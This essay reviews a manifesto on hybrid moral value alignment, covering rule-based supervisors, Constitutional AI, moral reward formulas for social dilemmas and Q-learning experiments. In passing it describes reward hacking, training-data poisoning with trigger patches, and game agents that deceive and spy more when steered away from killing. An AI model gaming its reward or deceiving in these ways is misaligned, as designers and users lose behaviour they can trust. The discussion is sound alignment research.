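# Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi's Manifesto for Hybrid Moral Value Alignment

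## Rules, learning and the case for combining them

Value alignment is the part of AI research that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values. Machine ethics, an older field, studies how a computer or robot could make acceptable moral decisions on its own. Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi, of University College London, work where the two fields overlap. They propose that an AI agent should learn how to behave from experience, as most current systems do, while people explicitly state the moral principle that guides its learning. They call this method hybrid because it combines features of systems that follow fixed moral rules and systems that learn values from data.

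Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi posted the paper in December 2023 as *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, with three case studies. By its third version, in January 2025, it was titled *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, subtitled "a Manifesto", and had a fourth case study, on language models. Tennant's website lists it as a preprint and gives no journal. Tennant came to computer science from psychology and linguistics, and joined Google DeepMind as a student researcher in 2025. In her invited talk *Between Rules and Reasoning*, at a machine ethics workshop in January 2026, she still divided the field in the same way.

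### Agents, rewards and feedback

An agent, in this literature, is anything that can take actions or make choices in an environment, such as a program playing Pac-Man. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the reward. The agent's policy is its way of choosing an action in each state, and reinforcement learning (RL) improves the policy by trial and error so that the agent collects as much reward as it can over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the agent tries to maximise

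r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

In Q-learning, a common form of RL, the agent estimates a value Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s. This value is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally from then on. The values fit in a table if the environment is small, but in larger environments a neural network estimates them, which also provides reasonable estimates for states the agent has never encountered. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but occasionally acts at random because it might otherwise never find a better one. Developers often train language models with other RL algorithms, such as PPO, that adjust the policy directly.

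An agent trained by reinforcement learning (RL) learns whatever behaviour earns reward, moral or not, so the source of the reward matters a great deal. In a game, developers can use the score, but for a conversation they need another source. In inverse reinforcement learning, they supply demonstrations by an expert, usually a person, and the program works out a reward function that would account for them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a language model that can already produce text. People rank several of its outputs, developers fit a second model (the reward model) to those rankings, and RL then shifts the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

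### From a pair of terms to a continuum

The terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" entered machine ethics largely through the philosopher Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach, of Yale's bioethics centre. With the consultant Iva Smit, they used both terms, along with "hybrid", in the subtitle of *Artificial Morality* (2005). In *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), the three described the top-down approach as encoding a particular ethical theory in software and using it to rank options. Their bottom-up strategies included genetic algorithms and learning algorithms. They had doubts about both approaches. The principles philosophers propose often recommend incompatible actions or none at all, and an agent that must weigh every consequence of an act would never finish computing. They also doubted learning because children develop morals in roughly this way, and the process is already unreliable in humans.

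Tennant and colleagues stretch the distinction into a continuum and place present-day techniques along it. The table follows their ordering.

| Position | Example | What people write down | What the system learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully top-down | Moral rules in formal logic | Every rule and exception | Nothing about morals | Gaps and conflicts between rules |
| Hybrid, near the top-down end | A logical supervisor over an RL agent | Norms on actions | How to do its task within the norms | Someone must be able to formalise the norms |
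| Hybrid, middle | Moral rewards | A formula that scores behaviour | Which behaviour scores best | Needs clear payoffs |
| Hybrid, near the bottom-up end | Constitutional AI | Principles in ordinary language | How the principles apply to its outputs | People can't easily inspect what it learned |
| Fully bottom-up | RLHF, inverse RL | No moral principle | The values themselves | No guarantees, and open to reward hacking |

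Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi argue for hybrid approaches mostly by criticizing the use of rules or learning alone. Rules are useful because people can read and check them. But many moral preferences are hard to state formally, either because they are vague or because nobody thought to mention them, and rules can conflict. The manifesto's example of a conflict comes from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to stand by while one comes to harm. A robot that can save one person only by injuring another is deadlocked, because it breaks the law whatever it does.

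Learning became attractive largely because of that difficulty. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) recounts that some researchers turned to imitation and similar techniques to avoid specifying moral principles at all. RLHF has made language models less toxic without anyone having to define toxicity in every possible sentence. A learning agent can also adapt when a society's norms shift, and may accommodate contradictory preferences that would halt a rule-based system.

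RL also has considerable drawbacks. It needs a great deal of experience even in simple environments, so developers usually train agents in simulation, and a simulation of moral life detailed enough to be useful would be very hard to build. If the simulation misrepresents the world, the agent learns the wrong behaviour. Even in a good simulation, an agent may find a way to earn the highest reward without doing what the designer wanted, a problem known as reward hacking. An attacker can also poison the training data. In image recognition, adding a small patch of "trigger" pixels to a few training pictures can make a model misclassify any picture that contains the patch. Human raters disagree, and their culture influences their rankings. When several ordinary RL agents learn together in a social dilemma (a game where each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone is worse off if all do),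 they tend to become selfish.

A stated principle probably solves some of these problems. An agent learns faster from a reward that arrives at every step than from one that arrives rarely, and an explicit moral term can counter the incentive to play selfishly. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi also argue that encoding the moral value directly in a custom reward reduces the risk of reward hacking. That claim is harder to accept as it stands, because an agent can also satisfy a hand-written formula without doing what it was meant to encourage, and they concede that their formulas simplify morality. However, an auditor can read a formula and guess where it might fail, which is much harder with a reward model fitted to thousands of rankings.

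One of their objections to current practice also applies to their own examples. They cite the worry that fine-tuning, the extra training a language model gets after its initial training on text, merely puts an easily removed "safety wrapper" around an otherwise unchanged model. Both of the language-model methods in their case studies use fine-tuning.

### The supervisor and the constitution

The most rule-bound of the four case studies is a "normative supervisor" for RL agents. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) tested it on Pac-Man. Eating ghosts earns points in the game, so they wrote a "vegan" set of norms that forbids eating any ghost and a "vegetarian" set that permits eating only one of the ghosts.

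The supervisor uses deontic logic, the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. At each step it combines the facts of the current state with the norms, and a theorem prover (a program that draws logical conclusions) determines which actions comply. If the agent's learned policy picks a forbidden action, the supervisor substitutes a permitted one. If no action complies, it selects the lesser evil. It also logs each violation so people can see which norm failed and why.

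The logic is "defeasible", meaning that one rule can override another. Suppose one rule forbids action c whenever a is true, and a second requires c whenever b is true. If the designer ranks the second above the first, the prover derives that the agent must do c when both a and b are true. The designer can also add duties that apply only once the agent has broken another duty. This somewhat weakens the Asimov example, because deadlock is much more of a problem for a crude list of absolute rules than for rule-based systems in general, although somebody still has to foresee the conflict and rank the rules.

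Neufeld and colleagues also criticize the middle of the continuum. They argue that training an agent with moral rewards and penalties often gives limited guarantees, and that a designer who wants to change the norms has to retrain the policy from scratch. With a separate supervisor, the designer only has to edit the norms. However, the agent itself does not learn any morals. In the Pac-Man work, it has already learned to play, and the supervisor corrects it afterwards. The approach therefore fits awkwardly with a definition of "hybrid" in which the principle steers the learning.

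Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed for its Claude language models, is at the other edge of the hybrid range. It follows the general method of RLHF but uses a language model to judge responses. Developers write principles in plain English and use them to prompt the judging model, for example to choose the response "that's more ethical and moral". The principles draw on sources including the UN's declaration of human rights and technology companies' terms of service. The judging model's choices are used to train a reward model, and RL then adjusts the language model under training to score well on it.

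Tennant and colleagues rank this method as the most bottom-up of their cases because, although anyone can read the principles, the link the model has learned between a principle and its own behaviour is hard to read. They add that the original work used the principles only to make a model less harmful, which left open whether the method could promote other values.

### Two questions on one line

These placements seem to conflate where a principle came from with how it takes effect. People wrote the principles in both cases, so the values have much the same source. The supervisor sits near the top-down end because its norms take effect as hard constraints, and Constitutional AI sits near the bottom-up end because its principles take effect through training, which produces something opaque.

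A second paper on the supervisor, Neufeld (2022), illustrates the problem by using it during training to decide when to punish an agent. The norms and the logic can stay the same, but the method now works through the reward, so it belongs near the middle of the map. Other writers keep the questions separate. The survey *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes a normative dimension (which values an agent ought to follow) from a technical one (how to get it to follow them). Kim (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts methods only by the source of their values, separating those that copy existing human values from those that anchor alignment in a normative concept of value.

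An approach between rules and learning doesn't necessarily combine the strengths of both, although the manifesto's argument relies on the idea that it does. An agent that learns from a moral reward has a principle people can inspect, which is one attraction of rules, but it lacks a rule's power to block an action. A designer who wants both would have to add a constraint.

Bottom-up methods also involve some top-down choices. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, discuss a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. They suggest that it might have become a "demon wheelchair" had it learned on a crowded New York street. Whoever picked the well-behaved pedestrians had already applied an ethical standard. RLHF involves the same sort of choice, about whom to ask and what to ask them. When a company gives its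 raters a written guide to what makes one answer better than another, it states a principle to people instead of to a machine. Described this way, RLHF with a detailed guide closely resembles Constitutional AI.

Tennant and colleagues could fairly reply that raters are asked because they bring far more to the job than any guide contains. So the difference is probably one of degree and depends on how much the guide specifies.

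### Is the middle still thinly populated?

In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, Tennant describes the hybrid middle ground between rules and learning as "too sparsely populated". The manifesto says its case studies cover almost all existing hybrid approaches.

That may have been about right as a count of distinct research projects, but it was doubtful from the start as a description of how companies train the systems people use. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) reports that the company has used Constitutional AI on Claude since 2023, the year of the manifesto's first version, and that the constitution now plays a more central role. Claude uses the document to generate training material: conversations in which the constitution might matter, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. OpenAI has its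 own written standard, the Model Spec, and trains its reasoning models on the text of its safety policies, a method it introduced in December 2024 as "deliberative alignment".

Anthropic rewrote Claude's constitution in January 2026, partly because Claude struggled to apply the older guidelines to situations they didn't cover, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026). This is the familiar weakness of top-down rules, and it appeared here in a hybrid system. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, says Anthropic shifted from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles but kept some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. The model still has to learn these constraints because they are part of a training document, not a filter like the Pac-Man supervisor.

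So a narrower form of the claim still holds. Two of the leading companies now use principles written in ordinary language as a standard part of training. Moral principles written as mathematical rewards, which Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi build themselves, remain scarce, and their case would be stronger if they argued for these directly instead of for hybrids in general.

### A hybrid in which learning settles only facts

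Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson use "hybrid" quite differently in *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021). They start from the premise that no "ought" follows from an "is", so people doing something or approving of it doesn't make it right. They therefore want ethical theory to supply all the principles. In their approach, learning from data does "none of the normative work" and only establishes facts.

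Their 2019 paper shows the division of labour with a theft. Someone takes a watch from a shop display for two reasons: they want it, and they can get away with it. Write C(a) for "these reasons apply to agent a" and A(a) for "a steals the item". The principle of generalisation says that a's plan is ethical only if

◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

Here P means "it is physically possible that" and ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that". The arrow ⇒ₓ means that x takes the reasons to justify the act. For theft, this means the thief must be able to rationally believe that everyone with the same reasons could steal while those reasons still held for the thief. The thief can't believe this, because if everyone stole, shops would install security and nobody would get away with it. The test comes from ethics, but we need evidence, such as a survey of shop owners, to know whether the plan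 passes. An ambulance driver's plan to use the siren on every trip also fails if other drivers would start to ignore sirens once every ambulance driver did this.

In Tennant and colleagues' hybrid, a principle becomes a training signal, and the agent learns by trial and error how to act on it. Kim and colleagues considered this kind of arrangement in 2019, when they discussed Allen and Wallach's proposals. They saw practical advantages in trainers rewarding behaviour they already consider right, much as parents do, but did not think this amounted to genuine ethical reasoning. That isn't a problem for Allen and Wallach's goal, which was only to build machines that act *as if* they were moral agents. It is a more serious objection to the more ambitious goal in Tennant's 2026 talk, which is agents that "internalize moral goals".

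The rival scheme also has a serious practical limit. It tests action plans in a rule base, with the agent's reasons stated explicitly, but a neural network doesn't come with a list of its reasons.

### Whose values

A designer using either kind of hybrid still has to choose its principles. Kim and colleagues argue that their principles follow from what it means to act for reasons. Tennant and colleagues deliberately leave the choice open. They write that moral preferences vary with culture and politics, and they aim to show how one method can implement different moralities without promoting any of them. Allen, Wallach and Smit listed the choice of values among the unsolved practical problems in 2006, and Neufeld and colleagues ask whether engineers have any right to make that choice.

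The manifesto mentions Collective Constitutional AI, a variant of constitutional AI that takes its principles from the public, as a promising route to systems that reflect more than one outlook. Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, and conclude that where people reasonably disagree about morals, none of the three gives a controversial output enough justification or political legitimacy. Their argument seems to apply to moral rewards too, since whoever writes the reward formula takes a side before training begins.

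## How moral theories are written as rewards

Tennant and colleagues write moral principles as formulas that use the payoffs of social dilemmas, small games whose payoffs can be read off a table. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) introduced five such formulas, and the manifesto reprints them in one of its case studies.

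### Three games

In each game, two players choose at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives player M's payoff first, then player O's.

| Choices | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |
| M cooperates, O defects | 1, 4 | 2, 5 | 1, 4 |
| M defects, O cooperates | 4, 1 | 5, 2 | 4, 1 |
| Both defect | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

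In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator earns 4 instead of 3, and defecting against a defector earns 2 instead of 1. Two players who each follow their own interest therefore both defect and get 2 apiece, when cooperating would have earned them 3 each. Tennant and colleagues call the first temptation to defect greed and the second fear. The Volunteer's Dilemma involves only greed, because each player hopes the other will volunteer, though both get the lowest payoff if neither does. In the Stag Hunt, the only temptation is fear. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who doubts the other is safer hunting a hare alone.

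The manifesto says that in all three games the rational strategy keeps players from reaching the better joint outcome. That is too strong for the Stag Hunt, where a player facing a cooperator gets 5 by cooperating and only 4 by defecting.

In the iterated versions, the same players meet repeatedly, and each observes what both did on the previous step. Players can punish each other in later rounds, so cooperation can in principle be worthwhile. But learning agents begin by acting more or less at random, and against a random opponent in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD), defecting earns 3 on average and cooperating earns 2. Both agents therefore drift towards defection early on. Once both are defecting, an agent that cooperates alone sees its payoff drop from 2 to 1. In the other two games, both actions average 3 against a random opponent, so agents aren't initially pushed towards defection.

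### Rewards from inside the agent

Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when it doesn't depend on an outside reward. Someone may choose a job for its autonomy or interesting problems, even if another job pays better. RL researchers borrowed the idea, and an early success was the "curious" agent, which earns extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Moral rewards are similarly intrinsic. The game still produces payoffs, but the agent learns from a number based on a moral principle, either alongside the payoffs or, as in the five formulas below, in their place.

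The analogy is limited because a programmer writes both the agent's "intrinsic" reward and the game's payoffs, and the learning algorithm handles them identically. They differ in practice because the moral reward is part of the agent's design and can stay the same when the game changes.

### The five formulas

Let rₘ and rₒ be the game rewards of the moral agent M and its opponent O on the current step. Let aₘ be M's current action and pₒ be O's previous action, each either C (cooperate) or D (defect). M's moral reward R is then:

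- Utilitarian: R = rₘ + rₒ
- Deontological: R = −ξ if aₘ = D and pₒ = C, and 0 otherwise
- Virtue-equality: R = 1 − |rₘ − rₒ| / (rₘ + rₒ)
- Virtue-kindness: R = ξ if aₘ = C, and 0 otherwise
- Virtue-mixed: R = β(1 − |rₘ − rₒ| / (rₘ + rₒ)) + (1 − β)ξ̂ if aₘ = C, and only the β term otherwise

The penalty or bonus has size ξ, which Tennant and colleagues set to 5, the largest payoff in any of the three games. The weight β, between 0 and 1, sets how much equality counts relative to kindness, and their main experiments use 0.5. The kindness bonus ξ̂ is rescaled to 1 to match the equality score.

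The Utilitarian formula adds up everyone's welfare, following Jeremy Bentham. The Deontological formula penalises breaking the conditional cooperation norm, "do not defect against an opponent who has just cooperated". The Virtue-equality formula adapts the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so that 1 means perfectly equal payoffs.

Tennant and colleagues sort the formulas by two distinctions. The first is between consequences and norms, which is visible in the formulas themselves. The Utilitarian and equality formulas contain payoffs, the Deontological and kindness formulas contain only actions, and Virtue-mixed contains both. The second is between a morality that comes from society and one that comes from the agent's own values. They class the Deontological norm as external, the three virtues as internal, and utilitarianism as possibly either. The formulas don't reflect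 this second distinction. If a society enforced kindness as a rule, the formula would be the same, and presumably so would the trained agent.

An earlier paper, *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020), further develops the difference between penalties and bonuses. In its example, two agents come across a piece of garbage in the street. An agent receives a penalty for throwing it at the other, which a norm forbids, and a bonus for putting it in the wastebasket, which is praiseworthy but not required. The agent's total reward is its ordinary reward, minus the penalties, plus the bonuses. Virtue-kindness looks like a bonus of this sort, but with only two actions available, a bonus of 5 for cooperating gives the agent the same incentive as a penalty of 5 for defecting, so the formula can't distinguish a kind act from a duty.

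### The Prisoner's Dilemma worked through

This table applies each formula to one step of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with ξ = 5 and β = 0.5.

| M's reward | Both cooperate | M cooperates, O defects | M defects, O cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game reward | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Deontological | 0 | 0 | −5 if O cooperated last time, otherwise 0 | −5 if O cooperated last time, otherwise 0 |
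| Virtue-equality | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Virtue-kindness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Virtue-mixed | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The Utilitarian agent's reward is one point higher when it cooperates, whatever its opponent does (6 against 5 if the opponent cooperates, 5 against 4 if the opponent defects). The agent should therefore cooperate even with an opponent who always defects, receiving a payoff of 1 on every step while the opponent receives 4.

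The equality agent does best by copying its opponent. When one player defects alone, the payoffs are 4 and 1, and the reward is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. When both defect, the payoffs are equal and the reward is the maximum of 1, the same as for mutual cooperation, although both players are worse off. Mutual defection also earns a reward of 1 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where it is the worst joint outcome.

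The manifesto's longer list of possible rewards includes one that avoids part of this problem. It gives the agent the lower of the two players' payoffs, following John Rawls's idea that people should choose a distribution without knowing which place in it they will occupy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that reward is 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 1 when one player exploits the other. M would still do better by defecting against a defector, but it would no longer get the same reward for mutual defection as for mutual cooperation.

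The Deontological reward penalises an agent only for defecting against an opponent who has just cooperated. Two agents who keep defecting against each other therefore score 0 every round, the highest score possible, as does an agent that always cooperates. Tennant and colleagues report that the Deontological agents in the 2023 experiments did learn to cooperate with each other, but the formula alone doesn't require it.

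Virtue-kindness gives a reward of 5 for cooperating and has no term for the opponent's welfare, so it rewards kindness only as long as the action labelled "cooperate" helps the opponent. Virtue-mixed also favours cooperation against any opponent, at least when β is 0.5. Once β exceeds 0.625, defecting against a defector gives the higher reward on a single step.

So an agent can satisfy a formula without behaving as the formula's name suggests. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) points out that a reward for rescuing people from the water could teach an agent to push them in. A reader can find such mismatches in Tennant and colleagues' formulas by filling in a few cells by hand, but this gets much harder in an environment with thousands of states.

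### Thin versions of the theories

Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that their agents "implement very simplified forms of ethical systems". In the manifesto they reply that moral theories are also abstractions from a complicated human condition, yet have been useful in philosophy for centuries.

This is a fair defence of simplifying, but it doesn't show that a particular formula has kept the right parts. The Utilitarian formula keeps them fairly well, provided the payoffs measure welfare. The Deontological one keeps a single duty and leaves out any method of working out what our duties are, such as the generalisation test that Kim, Donaldson and Hooker apply to theft. It also represents the duty as a penalty, which a large enough reward could outweigh. If a designer adds the penalty to the game reward, an agent could gain by breaking the norm wherever defection earns more than 5 extra points.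 Defection earns only 1 extra point in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the penalty is large enough there, but it might earn 20 in another game.

The virtue formulas are probably the furthest from the moral theory they are meant to represent. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, treat a virtue as a habit that persists when incentives, partners or circumstances change. They would test for one by reversing the incentives or swapping the partner and checking whether the behaviour lasts. A bonus for each cooperative act might produce such a habit, but only experiments can show whether it does.

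### Where the numbers come from

Reward-based methods need clear numerical payoffs, and some of the formulas also need a discrete set of actions. The manifesto concedes that open-ended tasks usually have neither. If someone asks a chatbot whether to leave their job, for example, there is no table of payoffs for them and their family, and none of the possible replies is labelled "defect". Tennant and colleagues leave open how to obtain this structure while keeping principled control over the reward.

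Even with a full payoff table, calculating moral rewards requires assumptions. Adding two players' payoffs assumes that a point is worth the same to both. The equality formula also depends on where the scale starts. If every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose by 10, the reward for the unequal outcome would rise from 0.4 to 0.88, although the gap between the players would still be 3 points.

Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, object to programmers setting moral rewards by hand. They ask why a medical drone should lose 10 points for a minute's delay rather than 50, and note that published reward functions for self-driving cars penalise a collision by anything from 10 to 1,000. They propose basing rewards on models that experts in the field already trust. Their disaster-relief drone's reward comes from equations that predict deaths, people affected and damage costs from an area's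 GDP, size and population. A drone flying over a game reserve loses reward according to how much it disturbs the predator and prey populations in a standard model. In their simulations, this approach performed better and more consistently than hand-set rewards.

The designer still has to use judgement. Rigley and colleagues multiply the three disaster predictions together on the assumption that they matter equally, and they choose by hand a reward of 50 for reaching the destination. There is also no accepted equation for kindness. Hand-picked numbers are less of a problem for the simplest of Tennant and colleagues' agents, because an agent that learns only from the Deontological or the kindness reward has the same best policy whether the size of that reward, ξ, is 5 or 50. The size starts to matter when a designer combines the reward with something else.

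### One number for several values

Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner, but on the way you save a drowning child and miss the meal. You did the right thing, but you still owe your friend an apology because the promise counted too. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, use this case to separate the reasons for and against an act from the overall verdict on it. They argue that a single moral reward can represent only one kind of moral reason. The agent receives only a total, with no separate record of the broken promise.

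Virtue-mixed has the same problem. Against a defector, cooperating scores 0.4 for equality and 1 for kindness, while defecting scores 1 for equality and 0 for kindness. The two virtues conflict, but the agent receives only the blended rewards, 0.7 for cooperating and 0.5 for defecting, and learns to cooperate.

Multi-objective RL keeps the scores separate by giving the agent a list of rewards, one for each value. One option "Pareto-dominates" another if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. Against a cooperator, cooperating scores (1, 1) and defecting scores (0.4, 0), so cooperating dominates. Against a defector, cooperating scores (0.4, 1) and defecting scores (1, 0), so neither dominates. The values conflict here, and someone still has to decide how to trade them off. Most systems do this with a "scalarisation function" that combines the rewards into one number.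 Virtue-mixed is a simple example, with β as the weight.

Ghasemi and Crowley recommend multi-objective RL because it makes such trade-offs explicit, but they accept that moral values usually lack a common scale. They also wonder whether any standard RL agent can avoid reducing its ethics to one number in the end. Later work by Rodriguez-Soto's group gives values separate rewards. Knoks and Slavkovik see this as a partial remedy, limited because its ranking of the values is fixed. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a more bottom-up approach. It learns several values from people's comparisons of behaviour, on the grounds that a single objective can't capture diverse preferences.

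Tennant and colleagues also favour multi-objective rewards for more sophisticated agents. The objection therefore applies more to their five formulas, which each give the agent a single number, than to their general approach.

### Adjustable weights and later steering

In 2026 Sagar, in *Patronus*, tried separate moral scores in text adventure games. His system, MFT Patronus, uses Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A language model labels morally charged game states with the virtues and vices involved, and the system adjusts the agent's estimate Q of each action's value:

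Q′ = Q − γ × Σ wᵢ(viceᵢ − virtueᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight on foundation i, viceᵢ and virtueᵢ are its labels (0 or 1), and γ, set to 10, is the overall strength of the correction (not the discount factor). A designer can change an agent's moral priorities by changing the weights. With equal weights, the agent completed 6.29% of the games on average, close to the 6.55% of an agent with no moral correction, and committed about a third as many vices for the same progress.

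The evidence for adjustable priorities is weaker. Sagar checked 150 of the language model's judgements and found 19% completely wrong. In one game, the model labelled it as care when the game itself stopped agents from walking into danger, and without that game the apparent gain in virtue almost disappeared. Harm made up 63.5% of all labels, while loyalty and betrayal together made up under 3%, so the games barely tested the weight on loyalty. The formula also adds the five foundations into one penalty, so the agent still acts on a single number even though a designer can see the weights.

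Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, leave training alone and steer a finished agent while it plays. They train a classifier for each type of misconduct, such as killing or deception, and mix its preferences with the agent's own:

π(a) = (1 − α)P_agent(a) + αP_classifier(a)

π(a) is the final probability of action a, and α sets how much the classifiers count. This answers the complaint of Neufeld and colleagues that changing a moral reward means retraining the agent, since a designer only has to change α or swap a classifier.

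But the steered agent earns far fewer points. On a scale where a random player scores 100 for ethical violations, the unsteered agent scored 162 and earned about 30% of the available points. With α at 0.5, its violation score fell to about 100 and its share of the points to 15.6%. An older method that penalises harmful actions during training had a violation score of 106 and earned 27.7% of the points. That method looks like the better choice for a designer who already knows which values to train in.

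Test-time steering also faces conflicts between values. Mujtaba and colleagues found that agents steered away from killing tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the milder alternative to violence in the games. Their method weights all attributes equally when it steers by several at once, though few people think lying is as bad as killing.

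## Experiments with simple learning agents

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi first tested moral rewards on agents that couldn't use language and knew only a few recent moves. Their 2023 study trained these agents in pairs, and a 2024 study put them in populations of 16. The later work on language models takes its games and some of its rewards from these experiments.

### Learning in pairs

In the 2023 study, an agent observes what both players did on the previous step. That gives four possible states, and with two actions in each, everything the agent learns fits into a table of eight Q-values. After each step it updates one of them:

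Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

R is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available there. The term in brackets is the difference between a new estimate and the old one. The learning rate α, set to 0.01, controls how far each update moves the old estimate towards the new one, and γ is the discount factor, set to 0.9. All values start at 0, so a selfish agent that earns 4 on its first step raises the value of that action to 0.04.

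Tennant and colleagues tried every pairing of six types of agent: the five moral agents and a Selfish agent that learns from the game reward alone. Each pair played 10,000 steps of one game, and the researchers ran each pairing 100 times. The agents moved entirely at random at first, and the share of random moves fell steadily to zero by the end of each run. As a benchmark, each type also learned against four opponents with fixed strategies: always cooperate, always defect, play at random, and Tit for Tat, which copies the other player's last move.

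The study has three measures of social outcomes. Each one adds up a score over the 10,000 steps, using game rewards whatever the agents learned from:

- Total payoff: the same sum as the Utilitarian reward
- Equality: the same score as the Virtue-equality reward
- Lowest payoff: the game reward of whichever player earned less on that step

No agent in the study learned from the lowest payoff. Tennant and colleagues also recorded the actions each pair chose at the end of training, because payoffs alone don't show whether an agent followed a norm.

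### Who cooperated and who exploited whom

Four of the moral types (Utilitarian, Deontological, Virtue-kindness and Virtue-mixed) behaved almost identically, so the table groups them as "the cooperative four". Percentages are shares of the 100 runs.

| Pairing | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of the cooperative four | Both cooperate, 100% | Both cooperate, 100% | Both cooperate, 100% |
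| Selfish against one of the four | Selfish exploits, 100% | Selfish exploits, 56–57%; both cooperate, over 40% | Both cooperate, over 55%; Selfish exploits, up to 43% |
| Selfish against Selfish | Both defect, 100% | Both cooperate, 21%; both defect, up to 25% | Both defect, 36% |
| Selfish against Virtue-equality | Both defect, 100% | Both cooperate, 34% | Both cooperate, 45%; both defect, 42% |
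| Virtue-equality against itself | Both defect, 50% | Both defect, 40% | Both defect, 48% |

The four cooperative agents never exploited anyone in any game, and pairs of them achieved the best results on all three social measures. But they could not protect themselves against a selfish opponent. In every run of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish agent ended up earning 4 per step and its moral partner 1. For the Utilitarian agent, this outcome follows from its formula.

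The Deontological agent defected in half the runs against the fixed opponent that always defects, but it always cooperated against the selfish learner. The conditional cooperation norm doesn't explain the difference, because once an opponent has defected, both actions are worth exactly 0 to this agent. Its choice then probably depends on something incidental, such as how the program breaks ties.

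Some of the exploitation in the Stag Hunt doesn't benefit the exploiter, because an agent that defects against a cooperator earns one point less than it would by cooperating. The Selfish agent learned to cooperate with the fixed cooperator every time, so its failures against moral learners probably come from training with partners that were also acting at random early on.

Mixing in some concern for equality didn't protect the Virtue-mixed agent from defectors. Based on the rewards for a single step, it should start defecting against them once the weight on equality, β, exceeds 0.625. In an appendix, Tennant and colleagues report that it did so only when β exceeded 0.8, at which point it behaved like a pure equality agent. This is probably because a selfish opponent still cooperates by accident through much of training, which makes cooperation seem to lead to more equal outcomes than it eventually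 does.

### Checking the manifesto's summary

According to the manifesto's summary of this study, all the moral types can learn fully cooperative policies given enough exploration and learning time, though the equality agent learns least efficiently. When agents explored little, making only 5% of their moves at random from the start, pairs of Utilitarian agents got stuck early and ended in each of the four possible combinations of actions about a quarter of the time. Deontological and kindness pairs still cooperated.

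The claim that equality agents are "able to learn full cooperation" is true only with certain partners. After 10,000 steps, they were still exploiting the four cooperative agents in 15–20% of runs in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 13% in the Stag Hunt. Their reward did not favor this, because against a reliable cooperator the most equal result comes from cooperating. When Tennant and colleagues extended training to 50,000 steps, the exploitation disappeared, but they report full cooperation only against Utilitarian, Deontological and kindness opponents. Against a selfish agent, the equality agent's best response is to defect. Against another equality agent, mutual defection already earns the maximum reward, so there is little reason to expect more training to change it.

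The payoffs explain the slowness. Against an opponent who moves at random, cooperating and defecting both give an average equality score of 0.7 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the equality agent learns almost nothing early in training. From the first step, a Utilitarian agent gets one extra point for cooperating. The equality agent can only learn to match its opponent once the opponent becomes predictable, and by then the equality agent is exploring less.

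The result is something of a problem for the formula, because equality agents, which were rewarded only for equality, scored worse on it than every other moral type.

### Choosing partners in a population

In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024), agents choose whom to play. In each of 30,000 rounds, each of the 16 agents sees the others' last moves and selects a partner, who has to play. The two then play one step of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each knowing only the other's last move. There are 16 games per round, and a popular agent may play several.

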